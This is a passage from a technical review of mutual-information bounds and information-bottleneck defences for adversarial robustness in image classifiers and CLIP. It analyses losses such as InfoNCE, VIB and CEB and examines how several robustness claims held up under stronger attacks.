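$$I(T;Z) \ge H(T) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(T \mid Z)\big].$$

The bound requires a decoder whose probabilities can be evaluated, which is easy for labels but hard for whole images. The bound also includes the entropy $H(T)$, which is constant if $T$ comes from the data or from a frozen model. Training can then ignore this term, but calculating the bound in bits still requires it.

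InfoNCE avoids the decoder. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it as a loss for picking the true partner out of a batch. For $K$ independent pairs $(t_i, z_i)$ and a scoring function $f$, called the critic, the bound is

$$I(T;Z) \ge \log K - \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{f(t_i,z_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(t_i,z_j)}}\right].$$

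InfoNCE needs only the pairs and the critic, which is often a cosine similarity divided by a temperature, as in CLIP. The original derivation of its lower bound on mutual information relied on an approximation, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved the bound without it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*.

MINE, the method of Belghazi and colleagues, trains a second network $g$ to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. It uses the formula

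$$I(T;Z) = \sup_g \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{p(t,z)}\big[g(t,z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(t)p(z)}\big[e^{g(t,z)}\big] \Big\}.$$

The first average runs over true pairs and the second over shuffled ones, in which $t$ and $z$ come from different images. Gradient ascent raises the difference. Any $g$ would give a valid lower bound if both averages were exact, but they are estimated from a batch, and Poole and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The gradients from small batches are also biased, and MINE reduces this bias by keeping a running average of the second term.

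### Three familiar losses as information bounds

The Barber–Agakov bound turns into a standard loss as soon as someone picks a simple decoder.

**Cross-entropy.** Let $T$ be the true label $Y$ and let the decoder be the model's own classifier. The average of $-\log q$ is then the cross-entropy, so

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}.$$

*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) gives this result in an equivalent form, in which the cross-entropy equals the true remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid Z)$ plus the decoder's KL error. The result also holds for attacked images. With 1,000 equally common labels, $H(Y)$ is 6.91 nats, so if the cross-entropy under attack is 2 nats, the embeddings of the attacked images must carry at least 4.91 nats (7.1 bits) of information about the label. TeCoA's loss is one such cross-entropy, with the candidate texts as the decoder.

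Kirsch and colleagues also show that a label drawn from the model's probabilities is wrong with probability at most $1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}$, which is 86% for a cross-entropy of 2 nats. A guarantee of 7.1 out of a possible 9.97 bits of information about the label is therefore compatible with frequent errors.

**KL matching.** The same step works when the target is the frozen CLIP's opinion instead of the truth. Draw a label $\hat{Y}_0$ at random from the frozen model's probabilities $p_0(x)$ for the clean image, and let the new model decode it from the attacked image $x'$. The cross-entropy is now the entropy of $p_0(x)$ plus a KL divergence. Subtracting the average entropy of $p_0(x)$ from $H(\hat{Y}_0)$ gives $I(\hat{Y}_0;X)$, the information that the clean image carries about the frozen model's prediction. The bound becomes

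$$I(\hat{Y}_0;Z) \ge I(\hat{Y}_0;X) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\big].$$

The first term on the right is constant, so the matching loss limits how much of this information the new model can lose. If the average divergence is 0.3 nats, the model loses at most 0.3 nats of information. AGFT minimises this divergence using a flattened version of $p_0$. The frozen-model term in PMG-AFT reverses the two distributions, so this derivation does not apply to it.

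**Squared distance.** Now let $T$ be the frozen model's embedding of the clean image, $\phi_0(x)$. The decoder is a Gaussian centred on the new embedding $\phi_\theta(x')$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. Its negative log-density is

$$-\log q = \frac{\|\phi_\theta(x')-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

Only the first term depends on the encoder, so maximising the bound for a fixed $\sigma$ means minimising the squared distance, which is FARE's loss. Barber and Agakov had already found that a Gaussian decoder with constant variance reduces their bound to mean squared reconstruction error. Agakov and Barber (2004), in *Variational Information Maximization in Gaussian Channels*, stress that this requires only the decoder to be Gaussian, not the data.

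The target $\phi_0$ must be frozen. If it could change, its entropy would no longer be constant, and the collapse that Sim-CLIP risks would give a perfect loss even though the embedding held no information.

The entropy of a continuous vector can be minus infinity, for instance when all embeddings have length one and so lie on a sphere. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the frozen embedding avoids this. With the noisy vector as $T$, the bound takes the same form as for KL matching:

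$$I(T;Z) \ge I(T;X) - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta(x')-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

PGD only approximates the largest distance the embedding can move within the perturbation budget, so the guarantee covers only attacks that move the embedding no further than PGD does.

### Matching as a choice of decoder

These derivations weaken the contrast between surrogate and information-preserving objectives. TeCoA, AGFT and FARE already raise lower bounds on mutual information. Starting from the Barber–Agakov bound and choosing either a decoder over the candidate texts or a simple Gaussian decoder leads to one of their losses.

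The decoder's variances also determine how heavily the loss penalises drift in each direction, and equal variances give FARE's penalty. TRAG, the method of Cui and colleagues, does not quite fit this scheme, because its weights depend on the clean image, which is not an input to the decoder.

An information-based loss behaves differently from matching when its decoder or critic is learned. van den Oord and colleagues used the critic $z^\top W t$ with a learned matrix $W$. Like the matrix in the alignment test of Malik and colleagues, $W$ can undo a rotation of CLIP's embeddings, so this loss tolerates changes that FARE penalises. The bottleneck objective also differs from matching, because it penalises information as well as rewarding it.

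The derivations show that a small loss guarantees a lot of information, but a large loss does not imply that any is missing. An encoder that reversed the sign of every number in CLIP's embeddings would produce a very large squared distance from the originals but lose no information. In a milder case described by Barber and Agakov, a projection has to reduce two dimensions to one, and least squares keeps the direction in which the data spread most, even if the other direction would identify every point exactly.

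The derivations also don't show that these losses work because they preserve information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) tested this for contrastive learning in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They modified InfoNCE by adding a case in which no pair in the batch matches, which made its estimates of mutual information much more accurate. The representations it learned were no better for later tasks, although a better measure of information should have improved them if the amount of information were what mattered.

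### How much information a bound can certify

The InfoNCE loss cannot be negative, so the bound cannot exceed $\log K$. With a batch of 512, the bound is at most 9 bits, but 1,000 equally likely labels carry 9.97 bits. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* calls this limit a "hard ceiling".

 As that 2026 paper adds, raising the ceiling takes a larger batch and far more computation.

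Ryu and colleagues prove that InfoNCE stays below the true mutual information for any finite batch, unless the two variables are independent. One reason is that other images in the batch may share the label, which makes the true partner ambiguous. With a batch of 512, a representation that identified all 1,000 labels perfectly would therefore give about 8.5 bits on average, rather than the maximum of 9.

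InfoNCE's shortfall is small for labels but very large for clean images. Van den Oord and colleagues estimate that an image may contain thousands of bits. Establishing a lower bound of even 100 bits with InfoNCE would require a batch of at least $2^{100}$ images.

MINE has no such ceiling, but its estimates become erratic when the mutual information is large. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that, with the best possible network and a large number $n$ of shuffled pairs, the variance is at least about $(e^I - 1)/n$, where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats. For a label perfectly identified among 1,000 equally likely classes, this is $999/n$, which a large batch keeps small, but for 100 nats no practical batch is large enough. The paper also tests whether several estimators obey basic rules, such as that two independent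 copies of a pair of images contain twice as much information as one. None passed all the tests on images.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that this difficulty extends beyond these methods. It considers any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For $N \ge 50$, the computed bound is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with a probability of at least 96%. With a million samples, this limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

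The proof compares the true distribution with an altered one, in which a limited number of equally likely outcomes replace all the rare ones. There are still enough of these outcomes that a sample of size $N$ will rarely contain the same one twice, so the two distributions produce the same pattern of repeats, although the altered one has low entropy. A method that does not overestimate the altered distribution's entropy must therefore also give a low estimate for the true one. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

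Under their theorem, a method that makes no assumptions about the data could guarantee 9.97 bits about a label, but not thousands of bits about an image. A loss such as squared distance can still be useful for training when its value in bits is unknown. With the best choice of $\sigma$, halving the average squared distance raises the Gaussian bound by half a bit per dimension, or 256 bits for a 512-dimensional embedding. But the bound also includes the entropy of the frozen embeddings, which nobody can certify from samples, so the total remains unknown.

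The true value of mutual information is sometimes useless as a training goal. If images are continuous and the network is deterministic, the mutual information between an image and its embedding can be infinite, because even one real number can store unlimited detail in its decimal places. Dividing every embedding by 1,000 would leave it infinite. Stored images have a finite number of possible pixel values, so their mutual information is finite, but any encoder that gives every image a different embedding still preserves all the information, however it arranges the embeddings.

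Adding noise makes the arrangement of the embeddings matter, because images with nearby embeddings become hard to tell apart. In a small experiment by Kirsch and colleagues, shrinking a noise-free representation did not affect the training error until rounding errors set in, but with noise, the error rose as the representation shrank. The designer must choose the noise level, which sets a scale of distance, much like $\sigma$ in the Gaussian decoder.

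### A classifier fooled on every image

In the earlier example with cats and dogs, an attack that swapped the classes left the mutual information unchanged. In the extreme case, the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. If both animals are equally common, its output under attack still carries one bit of information about the label, the most any representation could carry.

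An attack can even add information. If a classifier is right on 60% of clean images, with errors equally common for both animals, its output carries 0.029 bits of information about the true label. An attacker who knows the true labels and fools the classifier on every image raises this to one bit, in effect by encoding the label in the image.

This is a serious problem for an objective with a learned critic. MINE's second network, trained on attacked images and their labels, would learn the swap, and its estimate would be close to one bit. Training an encoder to maximise that estimate would not prevent the swap.

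The problem is worst with two classes, because a wrong prediction can only be the other class. With ten equally common classes and 0% accuracy, the information can be anywhere from 0.15 bits to the full 3.32 bits. It is lowest when the attack sends each image to a random wrong class, and highest when it sends all images of a class to the same wrong class, with a different wrong class for each.

### Counting only usable information

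Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its sender's plans, yet it is worthless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore restrict the decoder to a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$ and define usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big].$$

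The first term is the lowest loss that a decoder in the set can achieve without seeing $Z$, and the second is the lowest loss with $Z$. The set must also allow decoders to ignore $Z$, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the set contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

For the fooled classifier, the amount of usable information depends on which predictors the set contains. It is zero if the set contains only the classifier in use and constant guesses, because the best option under attack is then to guess. It is one bit again if the set contains all linear classifiers, because reversing the sign of a linear classifier's weights swaps its predictions. Training a new linear classifier on attacked embeddings would therefore not reveal the failure.

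The table compares the measures for a classifier that always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. The two classes are equally common, and errors are equally common on both. All values are in bits.

| Accuracy | Mutual information | Barber–Agakov bound with this classifier | Usable information, this classifier or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 60% | 0.029 | −0.420 | 0 |
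| 10% | 0.531 | −2.005 | 0 |
| 0% | 1.000 | −2.322 | 0 |

The last column is the bound with negative values replaced by zero, so using usable information to solve the problem of the fooled classifier amounts to returning to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the better training loss here because it still has a gradient when the classifier does worse than guessing, while usable information stays at zero.

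Usable information has other advantages as a measure. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from samples are reliable if the set of decoders is not too complex, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Processing can also create usable information, as decryption does. A correction step could therefore make the label readable again after an attack, although by the data-processing inequality it could not add any mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*

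(2026) describes the opposite situation, in which a representation encodes the label in such a complicated way that its mutual information with the label is high but its usable information is low.

A pointwise version of the measure gives each image its own value, which mutual information cannot do. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this value can be negative when a model would do better to ignore the input. In the last row of the table, an image that fools the classifier in use has a value of −2.32 bits if that classifier is the decoder.

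The same idea applies to information about the clean embedding. Xu and colleagues show that, for Gaussian decoders with a linear map, usable information is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. FARE and the alignment test of Malik and colleagues both measure how well a decoder can recover CLIP's embedding from the new one. FARE allows the decoder no map, so the new embedding itself has to match CLIP's, while the alignment test allows any linear map.

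For CLIP, it is hard to specify how much freedom the decoders should have. Each list of candidate texts defines a different classifier, and each text has to stay attached to its own class, or the set of decoders would again include the swap. Usable information for CLIP is therefore a separate label loss for every list a user might write. Nobody can train on all of them, which is a practical reason to keep matching the frozen embedding.

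## Information bottleneck defences

The losses described so far reward a model for keeping something, such as its predicted probabilities, its attention map or its embedding. An information bottleneck adds a penalty for keeping too much. Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 to look for a representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that predicts the label $Y$ well and contains little else about the input:

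$$\min\; -I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The first term rewards preserving label information. The second, the compression term, penalises information about the input, with weight $\beta \ge 0$.

### Why compression might help

An image may contain thousands of bits, but naming one of ten equally common classes takes only 3.32. Attackers use details that people ignore, so a representation with no room for those details should give them less to exploit. Fischer, who developed one of the methods below, attributed adversarial vulnerability to networks retaining too much information about their training data, according to Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. Most bottlenecks also add noise to the representation, which can mask small shifts. Bottlenecks need no adversarial examples during training, so they take much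 less computation than adversarial training.

This argument has a gap, because compression limits how many bits the representation holds about the image, but an attacker only has to change the bits that name the class. The label predicted by a cat-or-dog classifier holds at most one bit, and attacks change it easily. Robustness depends on which features of the image determine that bit. Suppose an animal's shape and a faint texture in its fur both identify the class perfectly. A representation that stores either one needs one bit and predicts the label equally well, so the objective has the same value for both, even if a pixel change of 2/255 can erase the texture. Both information terms describe clean images, and neither includes the size of a pixel change.

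### The variational and conditional versions

Alemi and colleagues made the objective trainable in 2017 with the variational information bottleneck, or VIB. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big].$$

For each image, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over representations, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in each dimension $i$. During training, the decoder $q$ predicts the label from a random sample $z$ of this distribution. The first term of the loss is the usual cross-entropy.

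The second term has to be an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, because training minimises it. The exact value would compare each image's distribution with the average over all images, which nobody knows. VIB uses a standard Gaussian $r(z)$ in its place, which can only raise the value. The penalty for one image is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right).$$

The penalty is zero only if the image's own distribution is the standard Gaussian. If that held for every image, $z$ would reveal nothing about any of them. Moving a mean away from zero or reducing the noise below unit variance increases the penalty.

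Fischer and Alemi's conditional entropy bottleneck, or CEB, gives each class its own reference distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + e^{-\rho}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid y)\big)\big].$$

A smaller $\rho$ means stronger compression. The reason for the change is that, when a network computes $Z$ from the image alone,

$$I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z \mid Y).$$

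VIB penalises all the information the representation carries about the image, including the label information that its first term rewards. CEB penalises only the information the representation carries about the image beyond its label.

CEB fixes all variances at one and learns a centre $m_y$ for each class, so its KL divergence reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\|\mu(x) - m_y\|_2^2$. If a one-dimensional encoder places every cat at +2 and every dog at −2, with noise of variance one, the representation holds at most one bit (0.69 nats), all of it about the label. The VIB penalty is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$ nats, while the CEB penalty is zero once its centres are at +2 and −2.

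CEB is thus a matching loss of the same form as FARE's squared distance, but its target is the class centre rather than the frozen model's embedding of the individual image. CEB's target erases differences between images of the same class, which FARE's target preserves. CEB's target therefore suits a classifier with fixed labels better than it suits CLIP, whose users may later ask about those differences.

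### Simpler penalties and other measures

Kirsch and colleagues replaced the compression term with quantities that take a line or two of code. They add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the representation, with variance $1/(2\pi e) \approx 0.059$ in each dimension. This noise has an entropy of exactly zero, which guarantees that

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) \le H(Z \mid Y) \le H(Z).$$

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so limiting the variance limits the entropy. The penalty can therefore be the logarithm of the variance within each class, the logarithm of the overall variance, or the average squared length of $z$. Apart from constants, the last is VIB's penalty with the noise level held fixed.

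On CIFAR-10, the squared-length penalty made networks more robust than training on cross-entropy alone. Kirsch and colleagues attacked with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full budget), DeepFool, PGD and another iterative attack similar to PGD, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. Robustness was highest with an intermediate amount of compression. Penalising the size of the network's weights instead made networks less robust than using no penalty. Yet the two kinds of model had followed similar paths during training when measured by their information about the image and the label, so the amount of information cannot by itself explain the difference in robustness. All four attacks also use the model's gradients, so misleading gradients could weaken all of them.

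The HSIC bottleneck drops mutual information altogether. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares two tables of similarities. For a batch of $m$ images, let $K_X$ contain the similarity of every pair of images and $K_Z$ the similarity of every pair of representations, and let the matrix $C$ subtract row and column averages. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_X\, C\, K_Z\, C)}{(m-1)^2}.$$

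The value is high if images that resemble each other also have similar representations. Training adds this value to the label loss as a penalty and subtracts the corresponding value for the labels. The method needs no decoder and no assumption about the distribution of $Z$, but the result is not in bits and depends on how the designer defines similarity. CKA, which Morelli and colleagues used to measure drift, is a rescaled version of the same criterion.

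*Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (Zhai and Zhang, 2021) keeps mutual information but estimates the compression term with MINE's second network, which raises its estimate of $I(X;Z)$ while the encoder lowers it. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, and the method does not train on adversarial examples. The estimate is a weak basis for compression, because an encoder can lower it by storing information in a form that the second network fails to detect. To save time, the method estimates the information from only the most influential pixels, which cannot share more information with $Z$ than the whole image does. Both choices tend to underestimate the information the encoder keeps, whereas VIB's bound can only overestimate it.

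They also suggest a rule for choosing $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls from a high value, the representation gains information about both the label and the image. Past a point called the "knee", it gains almost no more information about the label but keeps gaining information about the image. On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM peaked near the knee. With perturbations of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, their method kept 72.1% accuracy there, compared with 16.4% for VIB. On CIFAR-10 at 0.05, it kept 41.8%, less than the 46.5% of a network trained with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training. They tested with FGSM, a version of FGSM aimed at a chosen class, and DeepFool, but not with PGD.

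### The 2021 re-test

Fischer and Alemi reported that CEB models could beat adversarially trained ones under PGD without loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) re-tested such claims in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi, who helped develop both VIB and CEB, co-wrote the paper.

The first test used VIB models trained on MNIST with a 256-dimensional representation. Under FGSM, they were far more robust than the same network without a bottleneck. But at a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy should be no higher than the 10% expected from guessing. It was well above that, so the gradients must have been misleading the attack. The next test used PGD with 40 steps at a budget of 0.2, and accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. At a budget of 0.1, enough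 restarts made VIB models less robust than the network without a bottleneck.

On CIFAR-10, they trained CEB models and ordinary networks and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD from a single start, some of the ordinary networks exceeded the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. These networks had no defence, so the result showed only that the test was too weak. More restarts again reduced accuracy considerably.

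Korshunova and colleagues then combined three stronger attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and five restarts.
- APGD on the difference of logits ratio, also with 100 steps and five restarts.
- MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one after another, with 200 steps and ten restarts.

Under attack, the best CEB model kept 15.8% accuracy, with clean accuracy above 90%, while the ordinary networks kept none. Robust accuracy varied widely among models that differed only in their random seed, with ten seeds per setting. Korshunova and colleagues left out the runs that had collapsed to guessing, most of which had the strongest compression. The 15.8% therefore describes one favourable run rather than what a user could expect from the method. The researchers could not explain the variation. Poor starting weights and the difficulty of training bottlenecks may have contributed,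 and the attack may have failed on some models more than others.

They also plotted the loss around test images for this best model and found a largely flat surface, unlike the smooth slopes around images in adversarially trained models. On a flat surface, the cross-entropy gradient gives an attacker almost no direction to follow. CEB may contribute to this flatness, because an encoder that moves every image close to its class centre gives most images in a class nearly the same confident prediction. The loss does not penalise mistakes on attacked images, so the decision boundary can still be close enough for an attack to cross. The plots suggested that the model might be robust only to changes much smaller than 8/255.

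A problem with two features shows the gap between the ideal objective and the trained model. The label is +1 or −1. The first feature always has the same sign as the label and a size between 0 and 10. The second has a size of at most 1 and matches the label's sign 90% of the time. The sign of the first feature is one bit and predicts the label perfectly, so an ideal bottleneck would keep it and ignore the second feature. This would also be robust, because a change of 1 can reverse the first feature's sign in only a tenth of cases but can always give the second feature the wrong sign. But a simple VIB classifier used both features, and an attack that shifted only the second could fool it. Korshunova and colleagues do not know whether the cause was the training algorithm, the approximate bound or the conflict between the objective's two terms.

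In another artificial problem, one feature matches the label 95% of the time and 100 others are only weakly related to the label. VIB was more robust than a linear classifier on this problem, but only when it sampled noise at test time.

Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks add any robustness. A small gain is possible on CIFAR-10, where the best CEB models beat ordinary networks under the strongest attack. Even the best of them scored far below the roughly 44% that adversarial training achieves.

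### Checks offered in reply

Hua and colleagues cite the re-test as a motive for their method, CausalIB. They argue that an image's style, such as its background or colours, creates misleading correlations between images and labels. To separate style from content, they add several samples of random noise to the features of a VIB model. For each sample, they divide the change in the output by the strength of the noise, then penalise differences between these ratios. They justify this with causal theory, treating the noise as an instrumental variable, which affects the output only through the features and is unrelated to style.

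The table gives their accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the three models had adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20, white-box | PGD-20, black-box | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.06 | 30.48 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 91.93 | 41.89 | 22.81 | 23.31 | 18.60 |
| CausalIB | 91.76 | 54.11 | 35.89 | 36.02 | 28.7 |

Hua and colleagues list four checks to rule out gradient obfuscation, but two are the same, which leaves three: PGD should do more damage than FGSM, white-box attacks should do more damage than black-box ones, and accuracy should fall to guessing or below at very large budgets. CausalIB passes all three, but the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks offers little reassurance, because under PGD access to the weights gained the attacker only 0.13 points, less than the variation between runs. VIB fails the same check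 under FGSM, where the black-box attack reduced its accuracy to 39.40%.

They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with 20 steps, which left CausalIB with 35.44% accuracy. They call this attack adaptive, but it is a general-purpose attack that does not account for the model's noise. They report no attack that averages gradients over the noise. If the model samples noise at test time, as VIB normally does, even the AutoAttack figure may be too high.

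The noise defence that Popovic and colleagues examined passed the checks for all five warning signs but failed once the attack averaged its gradients. The defence is not a bottleneck, but one variant adds noise to the outputs of the network's layers, much as a bottleneck does. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, that variant raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 55.12%, but averaging the gradients lowered it to 42.64%. Averaging alone did not always reveal the problem. With another variant, accuracy was still 1.1 points higher than without noise under an averaged FGSM attack, but 2.9 points lower under averaged PGD. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the standard checks, and warn that even these may miss some cases. For bottlenecks that sample noise, averaged attacks are the most important test to add to the restarts and varied losses of the 2021 study.

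### Bottlenecks with adversarial training and distillation

Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining bottlenecks with adversarial training. In 2023, Kuang and colleagues did so with information bottleneck distillation, or IBD, in which a small student network learns from a larger teacher that has already had adversarial training. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) describe its loss in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*:

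$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x), y_t\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x'), y_t\big) + \beta \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \left\| T_i(x') - S_j(x') \right\|_2^2 .$$

$h$ is the student's prediction, $y_t$ the teacher's soft labels, $x$ the clean image and $x'$ the attacked one. $T_i$ and $S_j$ are features from layer $i$ of the teacher and layer $j$ of the student, converted to a common format. Learned weights $a_{ij}$ determine which layers to compare.

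The last term, which is meant to provide the compression, is a form of feature matching. VIB's penalty limits information about the image because its reference distribution is the same for every image. IBD instead uses the teacher's features as the reference, and these change with each image. A student that matches them perfectly holds as much information about the image as they do, so the term compresses only if the teacher's features are already compressed. IBD's robustness may therefore come from the teacher rather than from a bottleneck.

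Takahashi and colleagues added a second teacher, trained only on clean images, to recover some clean accuracy. In "double distillation", this teacher supplies the soft labels for clean images. In "joint distillation", the student also matches this teacher's features. They trained with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and tested with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. InfoAT adds a bottleneck objective to adversarial training, HBaR uses the HSIC bottleneck, and RSLAD is a distillation method without a bottleneck.

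| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40 | 47.76 | 56.21 | 25.48 |
| TRADES | 83.51 | 49.75 | 57.37 | 24.94 |
| HBaR | 85.07 | 49.75 | 59.09 | 25.25 |
| InfoAT | 83.99 | 49.78 | 59.13 | 25.52 |
| RSLAD | 83.40 | 51.49 | 58.05 | 28.39 |
| IBD | 83.62 | 51.78 | 58.28 | 29.04 |
| Joint distillation | 84.02 | 51.89 | 59.45 | 28.79 |

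These figures are more credible than those for bottlenecks alone, because all of these methods build on adversarial training. The two bottleneck distillation methods are about three points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD on CIFAR-10, and about five points less accurate on CIFAR-100. But the bottleneck seems to contribute little to robustness. HBaR and InfoAT are about as robust as TRADES, with slightly higher clean accuracy. IBD beats RSLAD by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, so most of its lead over ordinary adversarial training probably comes from distillation.

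Adding the second teacher makes a similarly small difference. Joint distillation gains 0.4 points of clean accuracy over IBD on CIFAR-10 but takes about one and a half times as long to train. On CIFAR-100, it gains 1.2 points of clean accuracy and loses a quarter of a point of robust accuracy. For a student with only a million weights, IBD alone was more robust than joint distillation, at 44.29% compared with 43.55%. In one training setup, the weights $a_{ij}$ all became equal, and removing the module that learns them raised IBD's robust accuracy by 0.1 points. The ablations do not remove the feature term, so they cannot show how much it adds.

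### Variants of 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still relies on the attacks that misled researchers before 2021. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses wrong labels in the training data. A bottleneck preserves information about the labels it is given, including wrong ones. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were random errors, a VIB model's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, while an ordinary network reached 79.4%. The paper's method, LaT-IB, uses two encoders, one meant to capture the correct labels and the other the errors. It compresses both and penalises any information they share once the label is known.

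The LaT-IB comparison under attack uses only FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, LaT-IB kept 60.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255. IBD, which used adversarial training, kept 60.65% at 8/255. LaT-IB had no adversarial training, so it is very unlikely to be truly robust to a budget three times as large. At 0.2, or 51/255, LaT-IB still kept 49.64% and plain VIB kept 36.63%. A single step of that size can easily overshoot the most damaging changes. Korshunova and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST before they switched to PGD with restarts.

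Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) used somewhat stronger attacks in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*. Spiking networks process an image over several time steps, and their units send each other brief pulses, which saves energy on specialised chips. The method, SCIB, uses CEB's idea of a separate reference distribution for each class but also learns the variances. With $m_{y,i}$ and $s_{y,i}$ for the learned mean and standard deviation of class $y$ in dimension $i$, the penalty is

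$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left( \ln\frac{s_{y,i}^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - m_{y,i})^2}{s_{y,i}^2} - 1 \right).$$

When a class's images vary a lot in some dimension, the model can learn a large $s_{y,i}$ there, which lowers the penalty on that variation. With four time steps on CIFAR-10, SCIB kept 26.65% accuracy under seven steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.02% for an undefended spiking network. With eight time steps, it kept only 16.09%.

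Zha and colleagues also used FGSM and an iterative attack that starts from the clean image, but they report neither AutoAttack nor averaging over noise. Spiking units make the problem worse. A pulse either occurs or does not, so it has no usable derivative, and the attacks have to follow an approximate gradient. The lack of a usable derivative is a known source of gradient obfuscation. The experiments also cannot show that conditional compression resists attacks better than VIB, because Zha and colleagues compared the two only under random noise, where SCIB's advantage was less than two percentage points in every setting. They present the robustness as a side effect of compression and do not claim to match adversarial training.

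In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) question the compression term, $I(X;Z)$. In a network without noise, this term is in theory either constant or infinite, so training cannot reduce it. Earlier studies had measured a fall, but largely because of how they estimated the term. When Westphal and colleagues repeated such measurements with five activation functions (the functions that a network's units apply to their inputs), the usual estimate showed compression with only one.

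They replace the term with one based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. If a label says whether two random bits differ, neither bit alone reveals anything about it, but together they determine it completely. For $N$ input features, with $X_{-i}$ for all of them except $X_i$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{Syn}(X \to Y) = I(X;Y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[I(X_{-i};Y) + I(X_i;Y)\big].$$

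For the two bits, this gives $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. Westphal and colleagues report that a complexity term built on this measure tracks a network's vulnerability to attack, while the usual compression term does not. This agrees with the results of Kirsch and colleagues, whose networks differed greatly in robustness despite similar measured information. Both findings suggest that lowering $I(X;Z)$ is a poor way to reduce vulnerability, even if a defence could measure $I(X;Z)$ accurately.

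## Preserving information about labels and clean images

A bottleneck penalises a model for storing details of the image. Other defences train a model to keep as much information as possible about the image, or about a text that describes it, when an attacker changes the image.

### Worst-case mutual information

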